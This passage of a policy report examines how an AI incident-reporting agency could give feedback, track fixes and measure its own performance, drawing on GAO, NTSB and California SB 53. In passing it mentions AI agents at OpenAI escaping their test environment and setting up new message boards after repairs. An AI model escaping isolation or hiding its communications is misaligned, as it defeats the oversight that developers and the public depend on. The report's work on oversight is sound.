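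California already has part of this arrangement, with an emergency office that receives reports and an Attorney General who can sue. It lacks the emergency order and any limit on using a report in the lawsuit. The White House's force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, according to EconoTimes. Both answer to the same leaders, and no published rule stops the subcommittees from sharing reports with each other. Johnson describes Senator Markey's proposed board as an investigative body, so someone else would need the power to act on its findings.

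## Feedback to reporters and measuring whether the agency works

Even an agency that can order a developer to stop a test needs to find out whether the order helped. This requires information to flow in four directions.

| Feedback | What it should contain | How often |
|---|---|---|
| To the reporter | A case number and a named analyst, whether the report matched any others, what the agency did | Same day, after each decision, and at least monthly until the case closes |
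| To other developers | What happened, under what conditions, and which precautions have worked | Urgent warnings immediately, other lessons every three months |
| To the agency | Whether a warning arrived in time, made sense and led the recipient to do anything | A few weeks after each warning |
| To lawmakers | Events the law didn't cover, powers the agency lacked, workload | Yearly, and after any serious incident that nobody had to report |

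Reporters are the easiest group for an agency to neglect. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer sends, but the reporting section of SB 53, as Counsel Stack publishes it, doesn't require the office to reply. Reporters who hear nothing back are less likely to report again. Federal inspectors general have found that companies hold back information partly because they don't understand how the government uses and protects it.

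A useful reply gives reporters information they couldn't have found on their own. If OpenAI had reported its agents' first escape in late May 2026, an agency could have told the company whether other developers had seen the same thing and what had stopped it, without naming those developers. NASA's aviation bulletins do something similar for pilots.

Lawmakers learned from the Hugging Face breach through the companies' own posts, not through the reporting system. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but Pho found that the law didn't cover the breach. By August, OpenAI was asking California to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The governor's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies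 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

This worked because the breach was famous. Lawmakers would probably never hear of a less publicized event below the threshold unless an agency told them. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on which companies the law should cover. Someone should also advise the legislature on which events those companies must report.

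### GAO's review of cyber threat sharing

The US government has shared cyber threat information with power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure for many years, but it still can't say how well this works. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) draws on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations, such as industry councils and information-sharing centers. The agencies used 11 methods to share information. All 14 gave briefings and sent written threat information, and seven of the agencies took incident reports.

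GAO asked open-ended questions about what helped and what got in the way. Twenty of the 21 organizations said that strong relationships helped. At least a third of them named each of these six problems:

| Problem | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside organizations (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Information that came too late | 7 | 3 |
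| Too little voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 |
| Information that recipients couldn't act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

These numbers are small, and they show how many agencies and outside organizations mentioned each problem, not how serious it was. Still, nine agencies complained that companies didn't volunteer enough information, while none of the outside organizations did. More than half of the outside organizations said they got information they couldn't act on, compared with about a third of the agencies. An agency that asks only its own staff how it is doing will tend to hear about problems caused by others.

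In March 2022 the FBI issued a notice about attacks on election officials that had happened the previous October. CISA said it received very few reports through its voluntary incident reporting system. An Energy Department program for detecting malicious activity was open to more than 3,000 companies, and 68 organizations took part.

In July 2023 the White House published a plan with eight initiatives that could ease these problems. GAO objected that none of them had an outcome measure, a way to tell whether the initiative had achieved its purpose. For example, one initiative was to issue the CIRCIA reporting rule by September 2025, which is an output. An outcome measure would be something like the share of companies warned before an attack reached them.

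In one of its two recommendations, GAO asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, to define outcome measures for the eight initiatives. The office agreed that the measures were missing but rejected the recommendation. In December 2024, its officials described efforts to add measures to a later version of the plan. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

The other recommendation was for CISA to assess whether the government had the right mix of sharing methods and whether to retire any. CISA agreed, and GAO considers the recommendation partly addressed. In September 2025 CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, but no evidence that it had compared the briefings with the other methods. The agendas are proof that the briefings took place, but not that attendees were better protected as a result.

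In a separate report on CISA's help for operators of industrial equipment, GAO recommended that CISA measure its customer service, and DHS agreed. An AI agency could do this from its first day by asking every recipient of a warning whether it arrived in time, whether they understood it, and what they did in response.

### How the NTSB follows its recommendations

The NTSB has a much better system for tracking its recommendations. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board addresses each one to the organizations best placed to act on it and follows it until it is closed, which usually takes several years. Anyone can look up a recommendation's status in a public database. The board closes it as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether the recipient has dealt with the problem.

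In September 2022, for example, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. The part that controlled the tail was missing a small lock ring and came apart in flight. The NTSB asked for changes to how mechanics inspect and assemble that part. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics disassemble or repair the part, and it told operators that certain moisture seals weren't approved. In April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, the NTSB closed three of its recommendations, having judged the response acceptable.

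In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed nine as unacceptable. It would be a mistake to divide 67 by 131. Most of the closed recommendations date from earlier years, and the NTSB counts each new recommendation once but counts closures separately for each recipient. Of the closures it did classify this way, 88 percent were acceptable:

67 ÷ (67 + 9) = 88 percent

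The older figures in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) are slightly lower, between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. They vary so little that they are probably cumulative rather than annual rates.

Journalists who counted differently found worse results. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation with InvestigateTV, looked at 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Another journalism center's analysis found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

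Part of the gap comes from recommendations that stay open. Suppose an agency makes 100 recommendations in one year. Five years later, recipients have carried out 40 and refused five, and 55 are still open. The acceptance rate excludes the open ones, so it is 40 ÷ 45, or 89 percent, although most of the dangers remain. An AI agency should instead publish the share of all the recommendations from a given year that recipients had carried out after one, two and five years.

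The NTSB can't force a recipient to adopt a recommendation. If the recipient refuses, the board can record the refusal publicly, repeat the recommendation after the next crash and appeal to Congress. It has been appealing to Congress since an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on the urgent recommendations the NTSB issued that March. But in July 2026, six months after its final report made 50 recommendations, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a statement about how many were still open (NTSB, 2026). WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reported that she called on lawmakers to do more.

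### Checking that developers fix failures

GovAI recommends that governments require developers to plan how they will fix the failures behind an incident. It also recommends that governments follow up to make sure that developers carry out these plans and that the rest of the industry learns the lessons. Under this approach the developer proposes the remedy, whereas the NTSB writes its own recommendations and waits for a response. That makes sense for AI because a developer knows its systems far better than an agency does, but the developer may choose whatever fix is cheapest and easiest to complete.

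The EU's code of practice helps somewhat, because developers that sign it report their corrective actions and, according to the Future of Life Institute, keep the documents for at least five years. But a developer can carry out a corrective action in full and still have the problem. A plan that listed OpenAI's repairs of early July 2026 would have been complete within days, but the agents soon had a new message board.

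The plan should therefore include a test that the fix could fail. OpenAI, for example, might have run the same models on the same kind of task in a properly isolated network while monitoring for any new way to pass messages. The plan should also give a date and name a person responsible.

The NTSB could check the seaplane manufacturer's work largely by reading the new manual. Some AI fixes are almost as easy to check, such as giving each test its own server. Changes to training are much harder to verify, and NIST's AI center, which already tests models, would be a better judge of them than an emergency office. Verifying ten fixes a year at 300 hours each, the time assumed earlier for analyzing a serious report, would occupy nearly two analysts.

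### Measures for an AI agency

An AI agency could start with five measures.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first warning | Hours from receiving a report to sending the first warning based on it; publish the median and the slowest case | Staff can improve it by sending hasty or trivial warnings |
| Reports that lead to action | Share of reports after which, within 90 days, the agency warns somebody, opens an investigation or gets a developer to change something | A very high share may mean that nobody is sending near misses |
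| Warned parties who acted | Share of recipients who checked or changed something because of the warning | People who ignored the warning are the least likely to answer |
| Repeat incidents | Number of incidents of a kind the agency had warned the same organization about at least 60 days before | The agency can make "kind" so narrow that nothing ever repeats |
| Serious incidents learned of from elsewhere | Share of known serious incidents that the agency first heard about from somebody other than the developer responsible | It leaves out incidents that nobody found |

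When some organizations don't reply, the agency can limit the resulting error by publishing a range for the share that acted on its warning. Suppose it warns 20 organizations, 12 reply and nine of those say they acted. If none of the other eight acted, the share is 9 ÷ 20, or 45 percent. If all of them did, it is 17 ÷ 20, or 85 percent. When the range is that wide, the agency should phone the organizations that didn't reply.

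The last measure is probably the most important, because an agency that doesn't receive the reports can't do anything else well. Most regimes would have scored badly in 2026, going by GovAI's account of how the recent incidents came to light.

The overlap between developers' reports and outside discoveries can also give a rough idea of how many incidents nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If developers report *a* serious incidents, outsiders independently discover *b*, and *m* incidents are on both lists, then:

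estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

With 12 reports, 10 outside discoveries and six incidents on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The agency knows of 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about four are missing. The real number is likely to be higher because the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. Incidents that damage another company's systems are easier for everyone to notice, and some developers report an incident only after an outsider has discovered it. With numbers this small, the estimate indicates the order of magnitude at most.

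Somebody outside the agency should check these figures. CISA couldn't show auditors how many indicators its sharing program had distributed. An AI agency can avoid that problem by automatically recording when it receives each report and when it sends each warning and reply.

### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of reports is easy to count but hard to interpret. Denmark's air traffic service received about 65 times as many reports once the law protected controllers who admitted mistakes, but this did not mean that Danish airspace had become 65 times as dangerous. A fall in reports could mean that companies are having fewer incidents or that they have stopped trusting the agency. Automated Indicator Sharing, for example, lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2024 even though attacks continued.

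Counting serious incidents and where the agency heard about them helps separate the explanations. Here an agency's reports double in a year, with two possible reasons:

| | Developers' reports | Known serious incidents | Of those, learned of from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Second year, if trust has grown | 200 | 11 | 1 |
| Second year, if danger has grown | 200 | 20 | 8 |

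If developers trust the agency more, they report many minor events they used to keep quiet about, and outsiders rarely report incidents the agency doesn't already know about. If AI systems have become more dangerous, outsiders find more serious incidents too. Real data will be messier than these invented figures, and better monitoring inside companies can produce much the same pattern as greater trust.

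Counts of AI incidents in the media are a poor measure of whether the agency works. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) shows that the monthly number of AI incidents reported in the press has generally risen since 2020. These counts reflect how many people use AI and how much journalists care about it, as well as how often it goes wrong.

An agency should be especially careful about setting itself a target for the number of reports it receives. Staff will encourage trivial reports if the target is to get more, and discourage everyone from reporting if it is to get fewer. The agency would do better to tell developers publicly that it welcomes a rise in reports in the first few years.

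### California's annual report

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the governor and the legislature with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that other laws forbid it to disclose.

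SB 53 doesn't specify any figures that the report must include, so the office could probably comply with a single page that gives the number of incidents in each of the law's four categories. CalMatters (2025) suggested that the report may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but noted that the public won't learn which models were responsible.

The first edition may contain very little, because even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reports. A report of zero incidents would be nearly impossible to interpret, because it could mean that the year was safe, that the definition was too narrow, or that a developer failed to report an incident. The last is plausible, since only three of the 13 companies that a Stanford University group on AI transparency studied regularly reported incidents, according to a report that CalMatters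 cited.

The office could make the report much more useful without any change in the law. The restrictions protect developers and the public, and would rarely prevent the office from describing its own performance. It could say how many incident reports it received, how long it took to call each developer back, how many warnings it sent and how many incidents it first learned about from the news. It could also describe events that fell just short of the threshold, which legislators need to know about to decide whether to move it. Rishi Bommasani, of the Stanford group, thinks the law's effect depends heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it, so the report should also say how many staff read the incident reports.

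Reporting once a year is also rather slow. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymized findings and recommendations from cyber incident reports every quarter, although CISA can't start until the rule takes effect. For California, a yearly report to lawmakers would be frequent enough if developers received the lessons from incidents separately and sooner.

### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI as of August 31, 2026. It gave each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, including one for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The organization calls the top two grades "relatively stable arrangements". Only six countries got one of these grades for incident reporting, compared with 16 for monitoring risks and 16 for setting standards.

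To get the second-highest grade for incident reporting, a country needs three things:

- an official channel for reports of AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- official records, published since 2024, of how it received, handled or reported specific AI incidents

To get the top grade, a country also needs formal arrangements to pass information on, plus either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents in public databases. A country with a law and a web form but no published cases gets the middle grade at best. France, Germany and Italy, for example, get credit for the EU's reporting duty, but that alone doesn't put them in the top two grades.

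The study's best feature is that it requires proof that somebody handled a report, since most comparisons of AI policy check only whether a law exists. But the researchers used only public information, and they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. A country whose agency handled every report well but secretly would get the same grade as one whose agency ignored them all. The sample is also unrepresentative, with 13 high-income countries and only three from the two lowest income groups. Most of the writing team came from Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries graded, although one of the study's two leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

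California's annual report might not count as proof under these criteria, because it will combine incidents instead of describing how the state handled specific ones. A short public note on each closed case would be stronger evidence. The office could leave out the developer's name and wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problem, as long as the note gave the date of the incident report, what the office did and when.
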